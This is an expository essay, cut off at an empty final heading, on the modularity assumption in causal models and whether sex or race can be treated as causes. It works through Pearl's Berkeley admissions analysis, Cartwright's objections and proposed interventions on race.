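# The modularity assumption in causal models of sex and race

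## Causal models and the Berkeley admissions example

In causal modelling, modularity is the assumption that an outside change to one causal mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Anyone who uses a structural causal model to predict the result of a change relies on it. Many researchers now include sex or race as a cause in such models to work out whether a university, an employer or an algorithm discriminates. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argued that this is a mistake, because much of what the models list as an effect of sex is part of what it is to have a sex as a social status. Their main example is admissions figures from the University of California, Berkeley, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl had already analysed and which most work on causal fairness repeats.

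### Variables, equations and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value from its direct causes and from unmodelled factors. In *The Foundations of Causal Inference*, Pearl (2010) uses the example of a disease X and a symptom Y, with the equation y = βx + u, where u covers everything other than the disease that could affect the symptom. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, with the right side determining the left. Rearranging the equation to put x on the left is valid algebra, but it makes it look as though the symptom influences the disease. A diagram of the model has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, so leaving out an arrow from Y to X amounts to claiming that the symptom has no direct influence on the disease.

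An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the fixed value x and leaves every other equation unchanged. On the diagram, it deletes the arrows into X. Observing that X = x changes nothing in the system and only narrows attention to the cases where X has that value.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, show the difference with an invented population. Half the people exercise, and none of those are overweight or have heart disease. Of the people who don't exercise, a third are overweight and a third have heart disease, independently of each other. Heart disease therefore affects one person in six overall. Among overweight people the rate is one in three, because none of them exercise, so being overweight is evidence of heart disease. It is not a cause, because the equation for heart disease contains exercise but not weight. If an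 intervention made everyone overweight, the rate would stay at one in six.

That calculation worked because the intervention on weight did not change the equation for heart disease. In the textbook chapter *The Effects of Interventions*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) acknowledge what they call a tacit assumption that an intervention has no "side effects", meaning that giving a person the value x does not directly alter later variables in some further way. Their example is a patient who has to take a drug against his or her religious objections, and who may recover differently from a patient who was simply assigned it. The modeller has to include any side effects in the model.

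In the notation of the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin, the potential outcome Y(x) is the value that Y would take for a given individual had X been x. Pearl treats this notation as equivalent to the do-notation because the distribution of Y(x) across a population is the distribution of Y under do(X = x).

### The Berkeley data

In the autumn of 1973, 12,763 people applied to Berkeley's graduate programmes. The university admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and about 35% of the 4,321 women, a gap much too large to attribute to chance. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell looked for the departments responsible and reported in *Science* in 1975 that the gap largely disappeared when they compared men and women within each department.

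The six largest departments show how this can happen. According to Barocas and colleagues, they admitted about 44% of men and 30% of women overall, yet four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men. One of those four admitted 82% of its female applicants and 62% of its male applicants. About half of the men applied to the two departments that were easiest to get into, but only about 7% of the women did. The department that was hardest to get into admitted 6% of men and 7% of women. Statisticians call this kind of reversal between overall and departmental rates Simpson's paradox. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole, and that women had been "shunted by their socialization and education" toward more crowded fields before they applied.

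Which comparison is the right one, overall or within departments? The figures alone can't settle it, since both comparisons are correct as arithmetic. Pearl's answer was to draw the causes. In Pearl's diagram there is a path Sex → Department → Admission and a further arrow Sex → Admission. The arrow into Department stands for whatever leads men and women to apply to different fields, and the arrow from Sex straight to Admission for any response to sex in the decision itself. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, write the same model as equations. With S for sex (which they take as binary for simplicity), D for department, and Y equal to 1 for an applicant who gets in and 0 for one who doesn't, these are:

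- S = h(U_S)
- D = f(S, U_D)
- Y = g(S, D, U_Y)

The U's are the unmodelled factors. In the simplest version of the model they are independent of one another, so nothing outside the diagram influences both the choice of department and the admissions decision.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let s be female and s′ male. D(s) is the department an applicant would choose if their sex were s, and Y(s, d) is the admission decision they would receive if their sex were s and they applied to department d. E is the average over all applicants, which here is the proportion admitted.

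The total effect of changing sex from female to male is E[Y(s′)] − E[Y(s)]. Department can change in response to sex, so this difference includes both the direct effect of sex on admission and its effect through department.

The controlled direct effect of sex is E[Y(s′, d)] − E[Y(s, d)], the change in the expected outcome when we put every applicant into department d and change sex from s to s′. This effect can differ by department.

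*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) defines the natural direct effect as E[Y(s′, D(s))] − E[Y(s, D(s))]. Each applicant stays in the department she would have chosen as a woman, and only the sex that enters the admission equation changes. If her department also changed with her sex, the difference would be the total effect. For Berkeley, according to Bhadane and colleagues, Pearl imagined an experiment in which all the women keep their choice of department but change the sex on the application form from female to male.

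The indirect effect holds sex fixed and changes the department: E[Y(s, D(s′))] − E[Y(s, D(s))]. The committee still treats the applicant as a woman, but she applies where she would have applied as a man. Pearl applies this to hiring. If a law forbids employers to ask about sex and they have no other way to tell, any preference for one sex that remains in their hiring is the indirect effect, through qualifications.

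The natural effects are hard to measure because Y(s′, D(s)) combines a person's choice as a woman with the decision on the same person as a man, and we can't observe anyone in both conditions in an ordinary experiment. But Pearl proves that we can calculate these effects from observed rates if the unmodelled factors are independent. We average the differences between male and female admission rates in each department, weighting each department by the share of women who apply to it.

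### A worked example

Suppose a university has two departments and equal numbers of men and women apply. Mathematics admits 60% of applicants of either sex and history admits 20%. If 70% of the men and 30% of the women apply to mathematics and the rest apply to history, the university admits 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48% of the men and 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32% of the women.

Changing sex from female to male raises the admission rate from 32% to 48%, a total effect of 16 percentage points. The controlled direct effect is zero in both departments, because each admits women and men at the same rate. To calculate the natural direct effect, we keep the women's choice of departments and apply the men's admission rates. The overall rate stays at 32%, so this effect is also zero. To calculate the indirect effect, we keep the women's admission rates and apply the men's choice of departments. This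 raises the overall rate to 48%, so the difference in choice of department accounts for all 16 points.

A small change to the numbers shows why it matters which direct effect one means. If mathematics instead admits 60% of men and 46% of women, and history admits 20% of men and 26% of women, the overall admission rates stay the same.

| | Same rates for both sexes | Different rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
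| Mathematics admits (men, women) | 60%, 60% | 60%, 46% |
| History admits (men, women) | 20%, 20% | 20%, 26% |
| University admits (men, women) | 48%, 32% | 48%, 32% |
| Controlled direct effect, mathematics | 0 | +14 points |
| Controlled direct effect, history | 0 | −6 points |
| Natural direct effect | 0 | 0 |
| Indirect effect | +16 points | +8 points |
| Total effect | +16 points | +16 points |

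Mathematics now favours men and history favours women, but the natural direct effect is still zero because so many more women apply to history that the two biases cancel (0.3 × 14 = 0.7 × 6). Bhadane and colleagues warn that a natural direct effect of zero does not imply that each department decides fairly.

The direct and indirect effects in the right-hand column also do not add up to the total, as they would in a linear model. Pearl shows that, in general, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change, which here is from male to female. If men kept their departments but were admitted at the women's rates, their overall admission rate would drop from 48% to 40%. The total effect is therefore 8 − (−8) = 16 percentage points.

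### When department and admission share a hidden cause

The analysis so far used the admission rates observed in each department to estimate what would happen if someone set the applicant's department. The statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel that this may fail. For example, if an applicant's state of residence affects both which department she applies to and whether she gets in, the men and women in one department are no longer comparable, and there might be bias even if their admission rates are equal.

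In the first version of the example, nobody knows how the applicants to history would have fared in mathematics. If a hidden cause is possible, all of them might have got in, or none. The bounds that Bhadane and colleagues use for this situation allow a controlled direct effect in mathematics anywhere from 46 points in favour of women to 54 points in favour of men. They also tested the real figures for the six largest Berkeley departments while allowing for a hidden cause. The figures fit a model with no arrow from Sex to Admission, but models with the arrow can produce the same figures. Bhadane and colleagues therefore conclude that it is impossible to tell from these data whether the admissions were fair.

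So the familiar conclusion that Berkeley's committees were fair depends on an assumption that the data can't establish. This is a problem of estimation, however, and Kruskal grants that there is a direct effect of sex to estimate.

### What the direct effect is supposed to show

Pearl uses the law to connect the direct effect to discrimination. He quotes a 1996 US federal appeals court ruling, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, which says the central question is whether the employer would have done the same had the employee been of a different race, sex or the like "and everything else had been the same". Pearl calls the condition for a natural direct effect a literal translation of that test. On this view, the parties to a lawsuit are not arguing about how sex affects qualifications or how qualifications affect hiring. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell likewise say that a company that discriminates by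 gender in hiring produces a direct effect of gender, "which is illegal in many cases". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann read Pearl as equating the direct effect in the Berkeley diagram with intentional discrimination. They add that this is at best an incomplete account of the US employment statute, under which it is enough that sex was one motivating factor among others.

Other researchers accept the diagram but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) calls treating only direct effects as discriminatory "a strong normative statement". *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that one can still judge the Berkeley outcome unfair because of what influenced the choice of department, such as socialisation. Barocas and colleagues imagine a department whose advertising put women off applying. That would be discrimination by the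 university, but the model would show it as an indirect effect. They draw a comparison with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a company for requiring a high school diploma for its better jobs. The diploma mediated the effect of race on employment, much as department choice mediates the effect of sex on admission.

These seem to me-too objections to a choice of path, and they leave the paths themselves alone.

 

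All of them concern which path should count as discrimination, and all assume that sex can have an effect along one path while the other is held fixed. The worked example made the same assumption. To find the natural direct effect, we changed women to men, kept them in the departments they had chosen as women, and calculated the result from the unchanged admission equation. But S also has an arrow into Department, so it must stand for something that influences whether people choose history or mathematics. This makes the change harder to picture than it would be if S were just a mark on a form. We therefore need to ask what we assumed about sex when we changed an applicant from a woman to a man and held her department fixed.

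## What the modularity assumption says

When we changed an applicant's sex and held her department fixed, we relied on modularity, which includes the assumptions that such an applicant is possible and that the committee would judge this applicant by the same rule as before.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann quote two statements of the modularity assumption. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward requires each equation to represent a distinct mechanism and adds that "distinct mechanisms should be changeable (in principle) independently of one another". Pearl and Jin Tian treat each variable together with its direct causes (a "family") as an autonomous physical mechanism that is "subject to change without influencing other mechanisms".

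Woodward had defended an earlier version with the philosopher Daniel Hausman in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (Hausman and Woodward 1999), which starts from the view that people can use causes to manipulate their effects. Cartwright (2009) finds two separate theses in the essay. The first is that an equation is a true causal law if it still holds when someone intervenes on the variables on its right-hand side. The second is that each effect can be manipulated separately. A set of equations is modular if intervening on some of the variables changes only the equations for those variables.

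### The truncated factorisation

The same idea has a form in probabilities. Suppose that the diagram has no loops and that the unmodelled factors are independent of one another. The probability of any combination of values is then a product with one term for each variable, namely its probability given its direct causes. For sex, department and admission this is

P(s, d, y) = P(s) × P(d | s) × P(y | s, d).

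If someone now sets the department, the product becomes

P(s, y | do(D = d)) = P(s) × P(y | s, d).

The middle term has gone, because the applicant's sex no longer has any influence on the department. The terms for sex and for admission are exactly what they were. In general, with pa_i standing for the values of the direct causes of variable V_i,

P(v | do(X = x)) = the product of P(v_i | pa_i) over all variables outside X,

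for every combination of values v in which X = x, and zero for every other combination. This is the truncated factorisation. *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks* gives an equivalent condition that one can check family by family: the probabilities of a variable given its direct causes must stay the same under every intervention outside that family.

At the university with unequal admission rates, men make up 70% of those who now apply to mathematics, so the department admits 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 46% = 55.8% of its applicants. If someone put every applicant to the university into mathematics, half of them would be men, and the formula gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 46% = 53%. The rate falls because the formula drops P(d | s), the term that accounts for men's larger share of mathematics applicants. The formula also assumes that the admission rates for men and women would stay at 60% and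 46%, but the admissions records don't show that they would.

### When a combination of values is impossible

Independent settability is the part of modularity that concerns which states are possible. It holds if someone could, in principle, set the variables to any combination of their values.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) discusses a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, one can say that it pecked because the object was crimson or because the object was red. Either claim makes sense in a model of its own. But suppose a modeller puts both variables into one model, where shade can be crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise and colour can be red or blue. Only four of the eight combinations can describe an object. Nobody can change an object from red to blue while its shade stays crimson, so there is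 no effect of colour on pecking with shade held fixed. Mechanism invariance, the other part of modularity, still holds, because the bird follows the same rule whichever object it is shown.

In the general case, a variable C is defined as g(A, B), so the only possible states of A, B and C are the triples (a, b, g(a, b)). Suppose A = a and B = b, and let c* be a value other than g(a, b). The intervention do(C = c*) replaces the equation for C and leaves the equations for A and B alone. If neither of those contains C, then A and B keep the values a and b, and the intervention should produce the state (a, b, c*), which is impossible.

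A modeller might draw the arrows the other way, from C to A and B, so that do(C = c*) can change A and B too. This avoids the contradiction for the total effect but not for the direct effect, because finding the direct effect of C requires holding A and B at a and b while C changes.

Suppose C is the total score on a test, A is the verbal half and B is the mathematics half. A candidate who scores 600 on each half can't raise the total from 1,200 to 1,300 without changing at least one half. The extra 100 points could be split between the halves in many ways, and a college that cares mostly about mathematics will respond differently to each. So "the effect of 100 more points" has no single value until someone specifies where the points come from.

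This equation has the same form as a causal one. A lamp that lights when either of two switches is down also obeys an equation of the form C = g(A, B), but an electrician can light it with both switches up by running a separate wire to it. The two equations differ in what their variables stand for, which cannot be determined from the algebra.

Lange and Kording (2025) make a similar point about concepts in *Causality in the human niche*. The relation between the concept "bicycle" and the property "has wheels" is not causal, and they suggest that this may explain why machine learning researchers disagree about whether categories cause data or data cause categories. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex and race have a similar relation to some of the things modellers list as their effects.

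### When the other mechanisms change

Mechanism invariance, the part of modularity that concerns the equations, holds if intervening on a variable leaves the equations for the other variables unchanged. It can fail even if every combination of the variables' values is possible.

The plan to put everyone into mathematics might cover 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 now apply there and 279 get in. Anyone, man or woman, could apply to mathematics, so the intervention is possible for each applicant. But if the department has only 279 places, it will admit 27.9% of the 1,000, not the 53% that the formula gives. The admission rule always depended on how many people applied, and the model had no variable for that. Adding one would give a rule that still holds under the intervention. The original formula is also close to right if only one applicant moves, since one more application hardly affects anyone's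 chances.

The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright has an example from engineering. Cartwright, in *Causation*, describes the part of a car's carburettor that controls how much fuel ("gas") enters a chamber before ignition. She writes four causal laws for it:

- The gas in the chamber depends on the airflow and on the gas leaving a device called the emulsion tube.
- The airflow depends on the air pressure in the chamber.
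- The gas leaving the emulsion tube depends on the gas in the tube and on the air pressure in the chamber.
- The air pressure in the chamber depends on the suction of the pistons and on the setting of the throttle valve.

Each law also contains at least one parameter for how strongly its causes act, and all of these parameters depend partly on the geometry of the chamber. To change one law, an engineer has to redesign the carburettor, which changes the other laws too. Cartwright concludes that modularity fails.

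Cartwright thinks engineers want modularity to fail. Pearl had illustrated it with a circuit in which each connection had its own physical mechanism, and she objects that this would waste space and materials in a carburettor, where one shape can serve several functions. The drawback of sharing a shape is that changes have side effects. Suppose someone widens the venturi, the narrow passage that the air flows through, to let more gas in and get more acceleration from the pedal. This also changes the drop in air pressure that sucks petrol out of the nozzle, so the attempt will probably be counterproductive.

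### Replies to the carburettor

Cartwright (2001) had already made a similar argument about a toaster in *Modularity*. The movement of a lever causes the rack to move and also breaks the electrical circuit. A common version of modularity requires each effect to have a cause of its own that could set it to any value, regardless of the values of the other effects. But the rack is bolted to the lever, so it is hard to see what the rack's own cause would be. Cartwright adds that if all causal systems were modular in this sense, nobody could build a bomb that was impossible to defuse.

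Hausman defended modularity by arguing that causes are always more complicated than the one or two factors we pick out, so any two effects will have some causes they don't share. For instance, a disturbance could affect the rack without affecting the circuit. Cartwright answers that modularity needs a disturbance that adds to or subtracts from the usual influence, whereas disturbances often destroy the link between cause and effect altogether. She also wouldn't count the bolts as the rack's own cause, because in her view they are part of what makes this the machine whose laws we are describing.

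The toaster still differs from the crimson card. Someone with a spanner could detach the rack and open it while the lever stayed where it was. The toaster would no longer work, but the state is possible, so the phrase "in principle" in Woodward's definition may cover it. The phrase does not cover a blue card whose shade is crimson, because that state is impossible.

Cartwright concludes in *Causation* that modularity is a feature of some causal systems, not of causation in general. In a modular system, it makes sense to ask how much an effect would change if someone intervened on its cause, and the question has a clear answer. For other systems, we need to ask different causal questions. If she is right, a system can be causal without being modular, so anyone who wants to conclude that sex or race causes nothing needs a further argument.

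The economists James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil raised a related complaint, quoted in Pearl's *More on Where Economic Modeling is Heading* (2007), that "shutting down one equation might also affect the parameters of the other equations". They proposed keeping all the equations and varying an outside variable that enters only one of them. If one more unit of the outside variable raises Y₂ by 2 and Y₁ by 6, and it affects Y₁ only through Y₂, then each unit of Y₂ raises Y₁ by 3. If the outside variable appears in several equations, they first remove it from all but one.

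Pearl replied that removing a variable from an equation also tampers with the equation, so the complaint would apply to their method as well. If an equation contains no observed outside variable, their method can't define the effect. He also thinks that many real decisions do shut down an equation. For example, a manufacturer who has always set its price according to cost, and now decides to double the price, has discarded its old pricing rule.

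In his reply to Cartwright, *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, Pearl (2007) distinguishes changes to a model's symbols from changes to the world, and says that replacing an equation on paper does not require physical modularity. No law or campaign available today can stop people smoking, yet scientists can define the effect of smoking on cancer and can sometimes work it out from feasible experiments.

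He also denies that shared parameters are a problem. If two objects are falling, gravity g fixes the acceleration of both:

- a₁ = g
- a₂ = g

No one can change g for only one of the objects, but someone can catch the first object and stop it. This replaces the first equation with a₁ = 0 and leaves the second unchanged. It overrides gravity's effect on the first object without changing gravity itself. Similarly, an engineer could fit a flow regulator to the emulsion tube and fix the outflow of gas without changing the geometry of the chamber. Pearl says he has yet to see an economic system that is not modular in this sense.

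The regulator example seems a good answer to the carburettor example. But it does not show that Cartwright was wrong about redesigns, because fitting a regulator and reshaping the chamber are different interventions with different results. In a passage that Pearl quotes, she had complained that real policies almost never change one thing so precisely. Pearl replies that a messy policy can be analysed as a combination of precise changes. That may well be right, provided that each of those changes could happen.

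This condition fails for variables related by definition. The hand can stop one object because an object's acceleration is distinct from the pull of gravity. But no one can hold a candidate's total score at 1,300 while both halves stay at 600. One can still delete the equation on paper, and the model will give a rate of pecking for a blue crimson card. Pearl accepts that whether such a quantity has anything to do with physically possible changes is "a totally different question". That is the question that matters here, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise it against him about social categories, which they say turn into something else when we try to change them in this way.

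Hausman and Woodward's dispute with Cartwright was mainly about a stronger principle, the causal Markov condition, under which, once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects give us further information about it. Hausman and Woodward had used modularity as a premise to argue that anyone who thinks of causes as means of manipulating their effects has to accept this condition. After Cartwright criticized the argument, they acknowledged gaps in it and rebuilt it in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), although some of her objections did not persuade them. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) then argued that their reasoning was still invalid and that its conclusion was weaker than the Markov condition. A different definition of modularity would repair the argument, but the comment expresses doubt that the repaired version offers much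 new insight. It is therefore uncertain how much follows from modularity. The exchange also leaves open the separate question of whether sex or race satisfies it.

### Five conditions that are easy to mistake for modularity

Modularity does not rule out confounding, which occurs when a hidden factor influences both a cause and its effect. In Kruskal's example the hidden factor was the applicant's state of residence, and all the mechanisms could still be modular. If someone set an applicant's department, the admission equation would stay the same, but we couldn't infer the result from the observed rates, and the truncated factorisation in its simple form would give wrong answers. Cartwright points out that in linear systems, tests based on intervention can give correct verdicts about causes even when the unmodelled factors are correlated. Modularity can also fail without confounding. An experimenter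 who shuffles the cards before showing them to the bird removes any confounding, but the pack still contains no card that is both blue and crimson.

Modularity is also compatible with interaction between causes. In the university with unequal rates, being a man raises an applicant's chance of admission in mathematics and lowers it in history, but a single admission equation describes both effects, and it can stay the same when someone intervenes on sex or department. Modularity would fail if the intervention changed the equation.

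A model can also be modular and contain a loop. Pearl gives an example with three variables that influence one another:

- Y₁ = aY₂ + cY₃ + U₁
- Y₂ = bY₁ + X + U₂
- Y₃ = dY₁ + U₃

Replacing the second equation with a fixed value of Y₂ and solving the other two gives the effect of Y₂ on Y₁. Each extra unit of Y₂ changes Y₁ by a/(1 − cd). With a = 2, c = 0.5 and d = 1, that is 4 units. Half of this is the immediate effect, and half comes from the feedback between Y₁ and Y₃. Heckman and Vytlacil's method gives the same answer. Cartwright's four carburettor laws, by contrast, contain no loop.

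Positivity requires every combination of values to occur in the data. If no woman applied to physics last year, positivity fails for women in physics, and nobody can estimate their admission rate from last year's records without further assumptions. Independent settability concerns which combinations are possible, so it may still hold, since a woman could apply next year. If settability fails, positivity must also fail, and a larger sample won't help. For example, no candidate in a sample of any size could have two halves of 600 and a total of 1,300.

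The last condition has a confusingly similar name, "independent mechanisms". Researchers in machine learning often assume it, meaning that the way a cause produces its effect carries no information about how common the different values of the cause are. Suppose an examiner finds that last year's median mark was 62 and makes 62 the pass mark from now on. Anyone who learns the pass mark learns something about the distribution of marks, so the mechanism and its inputs are not independent in this sense. But if a tutor now raises a student's mark from 58 to 65, the pass mark stays at 62 and the student passes. The intervention leaves the rule unchanged, as modularity requires.

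### What remains if modularity fails

A model that is not modular can't be relied on to predict the effects of interventions. The truncated factorisation drops the middle term and leaves the others unchanged. If the intervention would in fact change them, the result describes a situation that won't occur. The 53% for mathematics was a prediction of this kind.

The split into direct and indirect effects depends even more on modularity. As Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain, modularity allows a researcher to make several interventions at once and to let an influence run along one path while blocking another. The natural direct effect contains the term Y(s′, D(s)), the decision on an applicant who is a man but applies to the department he would have chosen as a woman. If no such applicant is possible, the term refers to nothing. If the applicant is possible but the committee would treat him by a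 different rule, the term has a true value that cannot be calculated from the existing admission rates.

Statistical descriptions remain valid even if the modularity assumption is false. The equation P(s, d, y) = P(s) × P(d | s) × P(y | s, d) follows from the rules of probability and is true of any three variables, whether or not any of them causes another. The same is true of P(y) × P(d | y) × P(s | d, y), which starts from the admission decision. The Berkeley admission rates are still correct, both overall and within departments. One can also use such figures to predict how the next applicant will fare, as long as nothing in the process changes.

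Statistical software won't necessarily reveal a problem. A linear regression can't estimate separate coefficients for a total test score and both of its halves, because any two of them determine the third. It can when the variables are more loosely related. In the Berkeley records, sex and department vary separately enough for a regression to give each a coefficient, but a researcher still has to decide whether the coefficient for sex describes the result of any possible change.

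Some causal knowledge can survive as well. Cartwright uses the placebo effect as an example. Giving patients a medicine may also make them feel cared for and hopeful, which can help them recover. Doctors usually compare these patients with a group given a sham treatment that raises hopes about as much, rather than look for a way to deliver the medicine without raising hopes. If 50% recover with the medicine and 40% with the sham, the medicine itself accounts for 10 percentage points, assuming that hope helps both groups equally. This works because a patient can have the hope without the medicine. Researchers couldn't design a similar control for the bird, since any card that is crimson is also red.

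## What could count as an intervention on sex or race

The intervention do(S = male) is easy to carry out in a causal model, but it is harder to say what would have to happen to a female applicant for the model's result to be true of her.

Some statisticians think that nothing could count as an intervention on sex or race, and that sex and race are therefore not causes. In *Causation and Manipulation*, Greiner traces this view to a 1986 article by the statistician Paul Holland, who reported that he and Rubin had once made up the motto "no causation without manipulation". Holland thought that a cause had to be something that could, in principle, be a treatment in an experiment, even if physical or ethical obstacles prevented anyone from ever running it. He thought that race could not be such a treatment.

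*Is race a cause?* (Marcellesi, 2013) sets out the argument. If race is a necessary property, a white person could not have been Black. The potential outcome Y(x) then has no value for the race the person doesn't have, so the effect of race, as a difference between potential outcomes, is undefined. If every cause must have an effect defined this way, race is not a cause.

Marcellesi rejects the last premise because of one of Holland's own cases. Holland doubted that achievement in primary school could be a treatment in an experiment, which would mean it can't influence the choice of secondary school. But it does, if only because it affects which schools will admit the child. Marcellesi also sees no reason why a state of affairs should be possible only if some experiment could bring it about.

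Clark and Madelyn Glymour disagreed with Holland in their 2014 commentary *Race and Sex Are Causes*. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, likewise regards manipulation as just a convenient way of finding out about causes. On his account, a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it, and sex is a cause because hormone levels and height respond to it. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* calls the controversy "something of a storm in a teacup" for epidemiology. It would be strange to deny that sex can cause a disease, but more care is needed with the claim that a group of white people would have had a 20% lower risk if they had been Afro-Caribbean.

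No one can remove the moon, but it is clear enough what its absence would do to the tides, so practical impossibility is not the main difficulty with intervening on sex or race. Philosophers sometimes ask instead whether someone of a different race or sex would still be the same person. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger 2023) argues that this is the wrong question. In a randomised drug trial, the control group shows how the treated patients would have done without the drug, because on average the two groups differ only in whether they took it. If treatment could not vary without all the patients' other properties varying too, no comparison could distinguish a drug that cures people from one taken only by people who would have recovered anyway.

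If race can vary independently of a person's other properties, we can tell whether it is a cause or merely evidence, even if the result is a different person. This condition, independent settability, is part of modularity, and it has to be checked separately for each change that someone might call an intervention on race or sex.

### Changing a fetus or a body

Marcellesi treats a person's race as a function of biological and environmental factors, and imagines an experiment that randomly assigns both, beginning 30 days after conception. The experimenters would assign the biological factors by genetic engineering and the environmental factors by swapping embryos between mothers. This would be immoral and is presumably beyond present technology, but it doesn't seem to break any law of nature. Marcellesi concedes that the experiment would not change a person's race if race depends on who their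 biological parents are.

Whatever the experimenters don't assign stays the same on average, and so does the society the child is born into. Everything later in life can change, including schooling and choice of career. The experiment therefore measures a total effect over a lifetime. We can't use it to determine whether an employer discriminated last week because, as Weinberger points out, a candidate who had lived her whole life as a person of another race would probably never have applied for that job.

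Before they can swap mothers, the experimenters also have to decide how much of the environment counts as part of race. A new mother comes with an income and a neighbourhood. If Black and white mothers differ in income, the experimenters can let household income change along with the mother, or they can match the mothers on income and get a different result.

Surgery or hormone treatment in adulthood changes much less, because it leaves the person's upbringing, education and work history as they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability* considers one reading of the claim that being female leads to discrimination, on which an operation that changed an applicant's sex but not her qualifications would change her expected salary or her chance of being hired. This reading concerns how other people treat an adult after the operation, so it can't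 explain why she applied to history rather than mathematics ten years earlier. The operation also has a likely side effect, since an employer who knows about it may react to the operation itself.

### Changing a record or a perception

A clerk could change the sex on an application form after the applicant has filled it in, as in the experiment Pearl imagined for Berkeley. Only one entry changes, and only people who read it can respond. Someone could change the race stated on a job application in the same way. Such an experiment shows whether readers respond to the entry, but it may miss discrimination if something else in the file, such as a degree from a women's college, reveals the applicant's sex or race. Changing a legal record can have wider effects. For example, in a country that conscripts only men, changing a person's sex from female to male in the civil register could lead to a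 year of military service.

In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) propose studying perceptions of a trait instead of the trait itself. The treatment then begins when the decision-maker first perceives a person's race, and researchers may hold fixed what came before. For example, if the treatment begins when an employer opens an application, researchers may compare applicants with the same education. If it began at conception, education would come after it, and this comparison would remove part of the effect. Greiner and Rubin illustrate their approach with studies of race in trial courts' death penalty decisions.

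Changing perceived sex or race is the right intervention if the question is whether an employer would have treated the same application differently. It does not explain how the applicants came to differ before the employer saw them. Weinberger considers a diagram in which race influences hiring both directly and through qualifications. A modeller can't just relabel the race variable "perceived race", because the employer's perception did not affect the candidate's present qualifications. Likewise, in the Berkeley example, if S stands for the sex that the admissions committee perceives, the arrow from S to Department must be removed.

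Another of Marcellesi's objections concerns a society with a single employer, who pays members of group A 30% less than equally qualified members of group B. Marcellesi argues that the obvious explanation is that they are As and the employer thinks less of As' work. If we had to say "perceived as As" instead, we would also have to say "perceived work experience". This objection seems weak, because an employer who believes a false CV is responding to perceived experience. Marcellesi also asks whose perception counts when there are many employers, which Greiner and Rubin acknowledge as a limitation. Weinberger adds that we can judge from callback rates whether discrimination is occurring without knowing how many people sat on the hiring committee.

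The last objection is that an employer who goes by skin colour will underpay some Bs and fail to underpay some As, so the discrimination seems to be by colour rather than race. This dispute is mostly about terminology. In *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a more basic doubt about whether researchers can separate the perception of race from the perception of other things relevant to the decision.

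### Changing one component

The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed in 2016 treating race as a "bundle of sticks", a set of elements such as skin colour and names, some of which are easier to change than others. The researcher changes one element relevant to the question and leaves the others as they are. The change can happen long after conception, so more of the person's history stays fixed than if the change happened at conception.

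Wasow and Sen (2025), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, recommend elements of race that vary closely with it but can still be changed. Surnames are one example. About 98% of people named Yoder are white, and about 90% of people named Washington are Black.

Weinberger objects that this does not explain why experimenters choose the names they do. Changing Washington to Yoder gives an employer very different information about the applicant's race. Changing it to Jefferson, a surname whose bearers are about 75% Black, replaces the same stick but gives much the same information. Weinberger therefore treats a name as a signal of race, not as a part of it.

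An experiment on one element also can't measure the effect of the whole bundle. Suppose an employer rejects anyone whose name or accent suggests that they are Black. If an applicant has both such a name and such an accent, separate experiments that change only the name or only the accent would each find no effect, even though changing both would get the applicant the job.

An element's importance can also vary by society. According to a study that Wasow and Sen quote, skin tone explains more economic variation in Haiti than ethnoracial categories do, whereas the categories play a larger role in Guatemala.

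### Changing social conditions instead

VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions adjusting for confounding*, describe an approach that leaves everyone's race as it is. They ask how much of a racial inequality would disappear if adult socioeconomic status had the same distribution in each group. Let R be 1 for Black people and 0 for white people, and let x be a level of socioeconomic status. Under their assumptions, the average outcome for Black people after the change is

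the sum over x of E[Y | R = 1, x] × P(x | R = 0).

Suppose 60% of Black adults and 20% of white adults are poor. A disease affects 30% of poor Black adults and 15% of other Black adults, and the figures for white adults are 25% and 10%. The overall rates are 24% for Black adults and 13% for white adults, a gap of 11 percentage points. If only 20% of Black adults were poor, their rate would be 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 15% = 18%. Equalising poverty rates would remove 6 points of the gap and leave 5.

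The arithmetic is the same as for the indirect effect in the admissions example, but here the intervention changes poverty, and no one has to imagine a Black person as white. The calculation still needs mechanism invariance, because it assumes that people lifted out of poverty would get the disease at the 15% rate of those who are not poor now. It also doesn't explain the remaining 5 points, which could reflect poverty in childhood, worse treatment by doctors or something else.

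VanderWeele and Robinson also discuss a stronger interpretation, in which the effect of race is the joint effect of a person's physical appearance, the parents' appearance, genetic background and cultural context. This interpretation is close to the embryo experiment. It requires that all four factors could hypothetically be changed and that researchers could adequately control for confounding.

### One value, several ways to reach it

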